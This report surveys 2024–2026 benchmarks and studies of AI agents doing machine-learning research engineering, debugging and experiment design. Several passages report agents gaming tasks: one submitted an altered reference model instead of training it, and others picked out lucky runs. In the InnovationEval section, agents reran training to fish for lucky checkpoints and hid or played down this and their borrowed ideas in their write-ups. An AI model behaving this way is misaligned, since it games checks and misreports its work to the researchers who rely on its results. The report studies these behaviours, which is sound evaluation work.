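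These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, and later agents have gone further. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model credit. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected the agents' manuscripts because of weaknesses in the research. Two projects are a small sample, but each was a whole project rather than a prepared exercise.

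### Why agents led on short budgets

PaperBench's agents made little progress after the first hour, which *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cites as the reason for stopping its own agents at one hour.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar pattern with its 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench. The benchmark has seven automatically scored research-engineering problems, and METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts. People and agents worked on the same problems under time limits, which makes the comparison more direct than one with an old Kaggle leaderboard. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, but people gained more from extra time and overtook them at longer time limits.

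Agents probably lead early partly because they can read the code and try several changes while a person is still working out what the program does. But that doesn't explain why they slow down. METR (2026) frames the puzzle as why someone who spends $1,000 on an agent that beats a human can't run it twice and get twice the gain.

METR models an agent as an apple-picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent quickly finds the kinds of improvement within its reach, so a second run adds little. A person works more slowly but can find improvements the agent can't, and so keeps gaining. The model implies that an agent's advantage depends on how much other agents have already done on the same problem, not on how much people have done.

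An agent can also get a high score in a short time by avoiding the work the task is meant to test. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, Neev Parikh of METR described an agent that skipped the training it was supposed to speed up. It submitted an altered copy of the reference model, which met all the task's criteria with no training time.

In July 2026, METR still described agents as ahead of people on small budgets and behind on large ones. Its evidence included a new test on a problem that many people had worked on for two years.

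### The NanoGPT speedrun as a natural experiment

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model starts with 124 million parameters, and contestants use eight H100 GPUs to reduce its prediction error on a fixed set of web text to 3.28. People and AI agents can both enter under the same rules, and the code for every record is public, so the contest works as a natural experiment for comparing them.

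According to an April 2026 note by METR, 36 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stood near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

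With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the note's author classified every record by how non-obvious the idea behind it was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon (record 3), an optimiser, or rule for updating the parameters, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2 |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | A way of giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens (record 62) |
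| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the amount of text per training step in three phases (record 46) |
| Shallow | A library upgrade or a changed setting | A newer version of PyTorch, the software the contest uses (record 7) |

Shallow and moderate changes made the program about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31-fold. The changes can also be classified by origin. Techniques taken from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions 1.6. Competently implementing known ideas therefore contributed more than inventing new ones, at least on a program that started far behind best practice. But these easy gains were running out. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

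One of the shallow records, record 12, closely resembles the sparse-attention task. A contributor made training 30% faster by moving the code to FlexAttention, a new library for programming different attention patterns. The library was sophisticated, but the contribution was mostly switching to it.

The official history credits four records to an AI agent together with a human:

- Hiverge (record 32) improved the distributed training and adjusted the connections that skip layers.
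- Locus (record 60) combined several steps of the error calculation into one GPU program.
- Aster (record 69) changed how a GPU program reads and writes memory.
- Station (record 72) raised the lowest learning rate and started training on shorter texts.

Station also found that the compiled code ignored a setting called window_size, a fault people had missed for months. Such a fault could make an agent's sparse-attention experiment look finished when the window had never changed.

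All four were specialised systems for machine-learning research rather than ordinary coding assistants. METR rates their records as shallow to moderate, and none depends on an invention. This fits the apple-picking model but doesn't confirm it, because METR points out that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. The history also doesn't show how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

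METR adds four cautions about drawing conclusions from the contest. Agents may have met the relevant ideas in their training data. The history leaves out failed attempts by both people and agents. An improvement to a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. This kind of training is only one part of AI research, so it is unclear how a speedup there would combine with the rest. The first caution mainly affects how to interpret agents' contributions, while the last two would apply even if people had set every record.

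*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns 19 of the contest's past records into tasks. In each task, an agent receives the previous record's code, with or without hints, and tries to reproduce the next improvement.

### Do people still gain more from larger budgets?

In its July 2026 test, METR started six expensive agent runs from record 78. It wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The budget includes the cost of the experiments and of either the model or the person's time.

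METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors to estimate the cost of human labor. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. It calls these estimates highly uncertain.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their final programs again, because the models had picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,000. METR estimated that a person would make training about 1.2% faster for $3,000. Its set-up wasted computing, with experiments making up 70 to 90% of most runs' cost, but METR judged from the shape of the curves that a cheaper set-up wouldn't greatly change the horizon.

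The RE-Bench pattern therefore still held in mid-2026, for agents working alone on a program that people had already optimised heavily. Stronger models have come out since. The expenditure horizon cannot be defined once agents no longer fall behind people at any budget. METR says that reaching that point across all frontier AI research would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

A result from two months earlier seems to suggest the opposite. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two coding agents a different track of the contest, in which the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser and a few related settings. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps,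 compared with a human record of 2,990.

However, the agents had a lot of help. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but also to stop rule-breaking or restart an agent. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions although it had been told to continue. Its final record built on an idea that a human contributor had published during the contest, which it found only after a restart. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with their own ideas, none beat the baseline. The agents were good at combining published methods and tuning them, at a scale no person would have the patience for. That is valuable engineering, and it is consistent with METR's result, since the human contributors weren't given the 14,000 GPU-hours that the agents had.

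### What the benchmarks of 2026 add

A score on any of these tests reflects the model, the scaffold's way of choosing what to try next, and the tools for editing and running code. A later version of *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) was designed to isolate the effect of how the scaffold chooses. All six scaffolds used the same model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same program for running experiments. Each of the 18 tasks starts from an established method in a public research codebase, in areas such as privacy or continual learning, and the agent has 100 experiments to improve it. The agent sees only validation results, and the benchmark then measures its best version on separate test data.

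The most elaborate scaffold, which explores a branching tree of changes, improved the starting method by an average of 19.3% of the range between the worst and best possible scores. A scaffold that keeps a change only if it helps averaged 19.2%. This simpler scaffold did well where many small changes helped but got stuck where few did. Zou and colleagues also found no significant link between a run's final result and how long it took or how many tokens it used.

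*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a much narrower skill, choosing an experiment's settings, such as the learning rate. The agent receives the logs and measurements of a first run from one of 30 research repositories, then chooses new settings five times, seeing the result after each choice. It writes no code. To save computing, each run uses about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 means no improvement on the first run, and 1 means matching the result the original researchers reported. For example, if accuracy was 70% at first and the researchers reported 80%, an agent ending at 74% scores 0.4.

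Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, compared with −0.03 for picking settings at random and 0.02 for the best conventional tuning method. Agents did worse when Huai and colleagues withheld the intermediate results, so the agents were making some use of those results. But they sometimes lost an earlier gain in a later step, and the score counts only the last run.

The newest of the three benchmarks, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), tests performance engineering. It sets agents nine separate goals for a small language model, including fewer parameters, less training time, lower memory use and faster answers. A change counts only if the model's prediction error stays below a fixed limit and its other resource use stays within bounds. In each search, an agent can run up to 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training on one GPU.

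With Claude Opus 5, the best scaffold for each goal cut the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million and the time needed to reach the required quality from ten minutes to three and a half. These gains are far larger than the percent or two in the speedrun, mainly because nobody had spent two years reducing this program's size or memory use, and because the error limit was slightly looser than what the program already achieved. The benchmark has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a person would have found the same savings. The results do support FML-bench's finding about scaffolds, since a plain search that tries one change at a time came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

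Chen and colleagues also checked whether the discoveries were useful outside the searches that produced them. They gave the collected ideas to a new search for better quality and trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached a lower error than the reference model after the same amount of training data and computation. But an hour on one GPU is a very small experiment, so the contest's problem of scale applies here too.

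### Which engineering tasks remain untested

The benchmarks cover writing and speeding up code much better than they cover running large experiments. None requires an agent to organise a training run across many machines, or to look after one for weeks, as the SmolLM3 team had to. Agents have to debug their code when it fails, but these benchmarks rarely score debugging separately, although SWE-bench does so for ordinary programming. The benchmarks also mostly leave out creating new datasets, which one of Owen's participants pointed out takes a lot of research effort.

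| Engineering task | Benchmarks that score it directly | Benchmarks where it comes up along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype engineering | MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, PaperBench, FML-bench | RE-Bench |
| Performance engineering | RE-Bench, NanoGPT speedrun, Auto-Research Arena | MLE-bench, through its time and memory limits |
| Debugging | None | All except AgentHPOBench, when the agent's own code fails |
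| Creating a dataset | None | PaperBench, for a few papers; MLE-bench, where the agent prepares data it has received |
| Organising distributed training | None across many machines | NanoGPT speedrun, on eight GPUs |
| Monitoring long training runs | None | AgentHPOBench, through the logs of short finished runs |

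## Which tests measure debugging, including errors that raise no warning?

To measure debugging separately from the rest of the engineering, a test has to start from code that already contains a fault. Few such tests cover all three steps of reproducing the fault, finding its cause and fixing it. Some give the agent a bug report with the exact command that fails, so it doesn't have to reproduce the fault itself. A test that only asks for the cause doesn't check whether the diagnosis would lead to a working fix.

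Someone must also notice a fault before debugging can start. An explicit error is easy to notice because the program stops or prints a message, but a silent error gives no such signal. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) studies faults in the shared code that machine-learning programs rely on. It makes much the same distinction, and counts even a program that hangs forever as a crash bug rather than a silent one.

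### A race between two queues of GPU work

Owen's debugging task involved a CUDA stream concurrency error. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. A program running on the CPU adds operations to a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish them. The GPU runs the operations within each stream in order, but operations in different streams can overlap or run in any order unless the programmer specifies one.

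Suppose a training program uses stream A to copy each batch of data into a buffer (a reserved area of GPU memory) and stream B to train on whatever the buffer holds. With two streams, the GPU can copy data while it trains.

1. The program queues a copy on stream A. The copy takes 4 milliseconds.
2. It immediately queues a training step on stream B, which still has earlier work to finish.
3. If the earlier work takes 5 milliseconds, the copy is complete before the training step reads the buffer. If the earlier work takes 3 milliseconds, the step finds about three-quarters of the new batch and a quarter of the old one.

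The program runs to the end either way. The timing depends on whatever else the GPU is doing, so two runs with identical settings can give different results.

A race like this is hard to reproduce. If the researcher prints the buffer to inspect it, the program has to wait for the GPU, which may give the copy time to finish and make the fault disappear. A better test is to turn on a setting that makes the program wait after every GPU operation. If the results become stable, the fault is probably in the order in which operations run.

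The repair needs only two events, which are markers that a stream can wait for. The programmer records the first on stream A after the copy and makes stream B wait for it before reading. The second, recorded on stream B after the read, keeps stream A from overwriting the buffer while stream B is still using it. An agent that added only one event might pass a quick test and leave half of the race in place. Making the program wait until the whole GPU is idle also works, but it loses the time that using two streams was meant to save.

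Some of Owen's participants thought this test was too simple because the error was clear and reproducible. An error caused by a race condition may be neither, so the difficulty depends on what the agent is given at the start. The task is much easier if the agent gets a command that triggers the fault every time than if it is told only that results vary.

Participants also worried that the error might be unlike the ones researchers meet, that it might already be in the model's training data, and that the bugs that matter might appear only at large scale. They suggested taking bugs from real projects, but had no solution to the problem of scale. One participant proposed finding an obscure bug on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and inventing a similar one, but conceded that a model might remember the original.

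### A wrong average that crashes nothing

Other silent errors happen on every run and are still easy to miss. During training, a program measures the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts each token, and averages it. Suppose the data arrive in two batches of unequal length:

| Batch | Tokens | Mean loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Long | 900 | 3.0 | 2,700 |
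| Both | 1,000 | 2.9 | 2,900 |

The correct average per token is 2,900 / 1,000 = 2.9. A program that averages the two batch means gets (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5. Both are plausible values for a loss, and the program doesn't crash.

If the program also uses this average to update the model, the model learns too much from short texts. Every token should have a weight of 1/1,000. The wrong average instead gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200 and each token in the long batch 1/2 × 1/900 = 1/1,800, so a token in the short batch counts nine times as much.

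A quick check can easily miss the fault, because both methods give 2.5 when each batch has 500 tokens. To expose it, the researcher has to process the same 1,000 tokens as a single batch and then as two batches of unequal size, and compare the results. The SmolLM3 team found its faulty random seeds with the same kind of comparison.

Here, reproducing the fault takes no effort and fixing it takes about one line. The hard part is suspecting the average, since 2.5 would be right if the researcher wanted every batch to count equally. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* identifies this as the basic obstacle to catching silent bugs automatically. A crash is almost always unwanted, but whether a result is correct depends on the function, the data and the context of the call, so no universal check can reliably catch all silent bugs.

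### How SWE-bench turns a repaired bug into a test

SWE-bench uses cases where programmers had already defined what counts as correct. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems, called issues. A developer who resolves an issue often submits new tests along with the repair. SWE-bench draws on such repairs from 12 popular Python projects and includes only those in which at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it, for a total of 2,294 tasks.

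The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the repair. It doesn't see the tests that will decide its score. When it has finished editing, the benchmark software runs two groups of them:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass. They check that the agent has solved the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests already passed and must still pass. They catch a repair that breaks something else.

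The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. For the averaging fault, a fail-to-pass test might check that batches of 100 and 900 tokens give 2.9. A pass-to-pass test might check that two batches of 500 tokens with the same two mean losses give 2.5. An agent that made the function always return 2.9 would pass the first test but fail the second.

This method suits ordinary software bugs. The person who opened the issue has noticed the fault and often explains how to reproduce it. The tests are quick to run, and they give the same answer every time. Failures in training often lack these features. A test for a race may pass by luck, and a test for the SmolLM3 fault would have needed two training runs on several GPUs. The cause may also be in the data or in a failing machine, where no change to the code will repair it. One of the 12 projects, scikit-learn, is itself a machine-learning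 library, so SWE-bench does include some bugs in machine-learning code. But a bug in a library function is much easier to isolate than one in a long training run. (OpenAI has since retired SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset, because of flaws in it.)

OpenAI has used a similar method on its own code. In Monorepo-Bench, the agent receives a human-written description of a change to a large internal code repository and tries to make it. Hidden tests, also written by people, check the result. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded on 59.33% of attempts and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on 54.00%. Because somebody had already worked out and described each change, an agent could score well without diagnosing anything.

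### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI also built a test solely of diagnosis, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 problems that arose in its own research and engineering. According to OpenAI, each problem took a team at the company more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The problems include unexplained drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle mistakes in code.

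The agent works in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, with access to the code as it was at the time and logs and data from the affected runs. It has to identify and explain the root cause, but it doesn't have to repair anything. The score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

OpenAI published results in its system cards, the reports on tests and safety measures that accompany its models. Scores were very low, and newer models did no better than older ones:

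| Model | Score | Equivalent successes in 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.16% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.5% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% (reported) | 2 |

The column of equivalent successes is inferred from the scores, which are all close to multiples of 1/120, as they would be if each model had tried each of the 20 problems six times. Each problem counts for 5% of the score, so the gap between the best and worst models is less than one and a half problems. That gap is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was worse at debugging than its predecessors, or that the small GPT-5.4 mini was better than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

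Later models have no scores on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company dropped it because a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. The September card for GPT-6 Astra also omits the test.

Unsolvable problems don't fully explain the low scores, however. Even if half of the 20 problems had been impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on the other half would have been only 16.7%. The models of early 2026 really were bad at this kind of diagnosis, but these results don't show how bad they were or how much GPT-6 has improved.

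### OpenAI's 41 research bugs

Results are very different on its replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. These bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5, with no significant improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 did better, and in September OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, or 32 of the 41 bugs if each counts once.

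GPT-5.5 thus scored about 50% on one set of OpenAI's bugs and under 6% on another. The gap is probably due in part to difficulty, since each problem in OpenAI-Proof Q&A took a team more than a day, whereas some of the 41 bugs took only hours. Unsolvable problems must also explain some of it. An agent's score at debugging research code therefore depends on which bugs are chosen at least as much as on which model is tested.

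OpenAI made very rough estimates of how long each of the 41 bugs would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the longer ones. For this analysis, an answer passed if it gave any help that would let the researcher continue, including a partial explanation of the cause. That standard is sensible for an assistant but lenient for an agent that is supposed to work alone.

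OpenAI considers debugging a likely early sign of wider research ability. Many of the tasks involve searching through a lot of information but don't require building new infrastructure, so models should be able to do them fairly early. Even so, OpenAI places Astra's 78.05% below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

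The evaluation also includes six tasks in which the model looks, without hints, for misbehaviour by another AI system or for a badly designed training environment. These come closest to testing whether an agent can notice a fault by itself. OpenAI reports no separate score for them, and it doesn't state how many of the 41 bugs were silent. Keeping the bugs private reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers, which was the weakness of using Stack Overflow, but it also prevents outside researchers from examining the tasks or repeating the test.

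### Benchmarks for silent errors

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a benchmark made entirely of silent errors. In SilentTrain Bench, each task is a complete code repository with one fault that never raises an error. Examples include:

- A compiled optimiser that reuses out-of-date information when a parameter no longer has a gradient, the signal that tells the optimiser how to change it.
- An epoch, or pass through the training data, that finishes without processing a batch.
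- A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its sub-networks, whose reported total loss omits an extra term that belongs in it.

Like the averaging example, the mixture-of-experts fault makes the program report a believable but wrong number. The faulty epoch is arguably worse, because the run appears to have completed training that didn't happen.

The agent has to reproduce the fault, repair it and run a command that shows the repaired behaviour. A hidden test then checks the repaired repository, and a language model judges the code changes, the log of what the agent ran and the agent's written answer. A good explanation without a working repair doesn't pass, unlike in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which graded only the explanation.

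The benchmark's designers developed these rules using feedback from running tasks. They required the agent to work from a complete repository and to submit a validation it had executed, and they replaced a fixed checker with one based on behaviour. Grading behaviour suits silent errors because there may be several correct repairs, and an agent can easily describe a cause without having tested it.

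| Test | Reproducing the fault | Finding the cause | Fixing it | What the agent starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Not scored | Only through the fix | Scored by hidden tests | A user's report and the old code |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Not scored | Scored by explanation | Not scored | Code, logs and data from a delayed project |
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Not scored separately | Scored | Scored, though OpenAI's analysis by difficulty accepts partial help | A research experiment with a real bug |
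| SilentTrain Bench | Required | Through the fix and the written answer | Scored by a hidden test and a judge | A repository with one silent fault |

Even SilentTrain Bench doesn't test whether an agent would notice a silent failure, because the task makes clear that there is a fault to repair. Noticing is the hardest part of handling many silent failures, since the training run looks healthy and the researcher doesn't know that anything is wrong. A test of noticing would need to include correct code and penalise false alarms, because otherwise an agent could catch every bug by calling every run faulty.

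Other recent work covers parts of the system beyond the training code. *Ekka* (2026) covers automated diagnosis of silent errors in inference, the stage at which a trained model produces its answers. Researchers score models on those answers, so a faulty inference program can make a well-trained model look worse than it is. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems, where several machines work together. This is closer to the cluster problems that took up one interviewee's working day than anything in SWE-bench. The study of deep-learning libraries uses language models to find new silent bugs by applying patterns from known ones to other parts of the code, with the aim of catching faults before they affect a researcher's experiment.

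### Would it help to fix only the easy errors?

Owen's participants disagreed about how valuable help with easy, explicit errors would be, and these tests are relevant to that disagreement. One optimist thought an agent could help by suggesting what to try next or drafting a patch for a simple bug, even if it never solved intermittent faults. A sceptic thought help with silent errors would be "infinitely more useful".

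Both could be right, because it depends on how debugging time divides between the two kinds of error. One participant suggested that debugging, broadly defined, takes 70 of every 100 coding hours. At that share, an agent that removed explicit errors completely would save 35 hours if they took up half of the debugging time, but only 7 if they took up a tenth of it, even if they made up nine-tenths of the bugs. Benchmarks count bugs, which doesn't show how much time each kind takes. The participant who wanted help with silent errors suggested tracking how researchers use their time and looking for the problems that take longest, including extremely hard bugs, before deciding what to test.

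The results since then favour the optimist on one point. The optimist had described partial answers that get someone moving again, and OpenAI's lenient analysis of its 41 bugs measured almost exactly that kind of help, on bugs that were not easy. Astra's later score suggests that agents can now resolve most bugs of that kind. Agents taking over technical support inside OpenAI also fits the view that help with common problems is worth having.

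The evidence is weaker for silent errors. In the sceptic's example, the researcher has already noticed the fault, because they can see that the results are mathematically wrong. An agent that can find and fix the fault would be a great help, and SilentTrain Bench tests roughly this situation. The SmolLM3 team, however, lost more time before noticing its fault than it did diagnosing it. Even an instant diagnosis would have saved the team less than a day.

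## Can AI agents decide which experiments to run and read the results?

An experiment can run without bugs and still be uninformative. In 2024, Owen rated it "unclear" how easily AI might take over detailed planning, which includes deciding which comparison to run, and put the analysis of results among the harder tasks. In several tests from 2026, agents had to do both as part of a whole project, so we can now see where the projects went wrong.

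### What makes an experiment informative

An experiment is informative if its outcome depends on whether the idea behind it is right. This requires a fair baseline. A new training method should be compared with the best existing one, with both tuned equally carefully and given the same amount of computing. If each step of the new method takes twice as long, comparing the two after 1,000 steps gives the new method twice the computing time.

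It also helps to change one thing at a time. When the SmolLM3 team suspected tensor parallelism, they trained the same small model with and without it. If they had also switched to new data, either change could have caused a gap between the two models.

Chance also affects scores, because a network starts from random values and reads its data in random order. Suppose a new method raises a score by 1 point on average, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1 point. If a researcher trains one model with each method, the better method will score lower about 24% of the time. Averaging eight runs of each reduces that to about 2%, but takes eight times as much computation. Statisticians call a test underpowered if it has too few runs, or too little data, to detect a real effect reliably.

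Finally, a test must be able to produce a result that would count against the idea. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues assigned to unpublished research questions ran a good test of this kind, though late in its project. It compared its method for steering a language model's personality with a rival method, using the same training budget for both. The comparison overturned the main claim of its draft.

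### A search for something as good as SDPO

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers the whole sequence from idea to conclusion. An agent has to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published, using a model that has not been exposed to their paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

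Owen and Bye express the results as a share of SDPO's gain. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, an agent that reached 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the changes that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

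Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Its result may understate what Anthropic's models could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

Neither agent made this clear in its write-up. Both had struggled to make progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol left them out.

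The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the agents' reasoning drew on. Owen and Bye point out that none of this was directly untrue. They couldn't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The agents could not be trusted with the analysis. A researcher who read only the two write-ups would have wrongly concluded that both projects had found something new. To catch the error, the researcher would have had to go back through the runs and work out which gains came from the method.

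### What happened when the agents knew the idea

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. So they couldn't be used to test whether AI can invent such a method, but they made it possible to test whether an agent can carry one out.

Astra got the highest score of all the models, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and dropped it after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change added little to the score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

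This is the most useful finding in the study because it separates the quality of the idea from the work of testing it. Fable 5.1 had a method that was known to work, but concluded from its own experiments that the method didn't work. In 2024, one of Owen's participants worried about not knowing whether to blame the method or the agent's code when an experiment failed. In this case, the published result suggests that the problem was the implementation or the choice of settings.

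Ideas still matter despite this finding. Astra, which had the best score, already knew that SDPO was the answer, and the two models that didn't know SDPO came up with few ideas of their own. But Astra was also a newer model, so its lead may owe as much to general ability as to knowing the answer.

### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark from earlier in the year, had supported the same conclusion. It uses five papers that earned special recognition at leading conferences in 2025. It removes the new method from each paper's code repository but keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat. An agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The five projects divide into 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting.

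An agent using GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest older method in one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

The one success was on a method for explaining a model's predictions about time series. On one version of the main measure, the agent beat the human researchers' method by 0.589 to 0.463. On the other version, its best score was 0.525, below both the researchers' method (0.602) and the older method the agent had started with (0.573).

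On the other projects, the agent's best results could look closer to success than they were. In continual learning, where a model learns new classes of images without forgetting the old ones, the agent's best attempt reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the human method withheld from it. But the older method that came with the code already reached 86.8%, so the agent would have scored higher by submitting that method unchanged. The agent's three attempts averaged only 30.8%.

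The agent also kept proposing the same method under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the continual-learning project, and in every one the agent combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing parameters important to earlier tasks. They suspect that the older methods visible in the code led the agent to this combination. The instructions encouraged it to search the literature, but it seldom got ideas from it.

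To find out whether ideas were the main problem, the researchers gave the agent a short description of each withheld method, without code or settings. It still failed to beat the older methods. In the worst case, the method was a generator that produces extra training data for a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error. The agent's plan explained the idea correctly, but the generator in its program never produced any data. The system ended with an average score of 71, against 4,101 for the original.

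Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. But judging by their results, the description seems to have helped more than this implies. Hinted attempts averaged 0.53 of the human method's score, compared with 0.39 for ordinary attempts, and completed 56% of sub-tasks, roughly double the ordinary share. Neither difference is firm, because each project had only one hinted attempt. The results are also for GPT-5, which is now several generations old.

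This complicates the view that ideas are hard and implementation is easy. Most of Owen's participants expected automation to reach implementation first, and agents do now write and run experimental code without much help. But implementation also includes making sure that the program does what the idea requires, choosing settings that give the idea a fair chance, and deciding whether a bad result is due to the idea or the code. These tasks depend on planning and analysis, so an agent can be good at coding and still fail to implement a method. This makes the order the participants predicted less clear.

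### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents complete the engineering but fail at planning. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent attempts the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the attempt as they would a conference submission. The answer is not in the agent's training data or on the web, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

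One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tables a model receives no longer resemble its training data. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the agents' papers scored 2 and 1.

Engineering was not the reason, since the agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the agents' scaffold. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their own collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Respondents gave the papers a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

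The agents' initial ideas were sound as well. Reviewers of both papers found that the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents had trouble judging whether those hypotheses were any good. The agent on the persona project had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial data, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting such changes. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

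Underpowered tests are most harmful when an agent uses them to discard ideas. In the example of the 1-point gain, a single comparison would lead the agent to reject a good idea about a quarter of the time. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and then moved to less interesting ones, so they discarded the most valuable candidates first, on the basis of weak tests.

The agents could have noticed this from their feedback. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had enough money to start again, since both finished with less than half of their $3,000 spent.

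Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether their set-up was at fault. Sol did better in one respect, finding a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between sources. But it also ran underpowered tests, and it had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it came to scale up a promising one.

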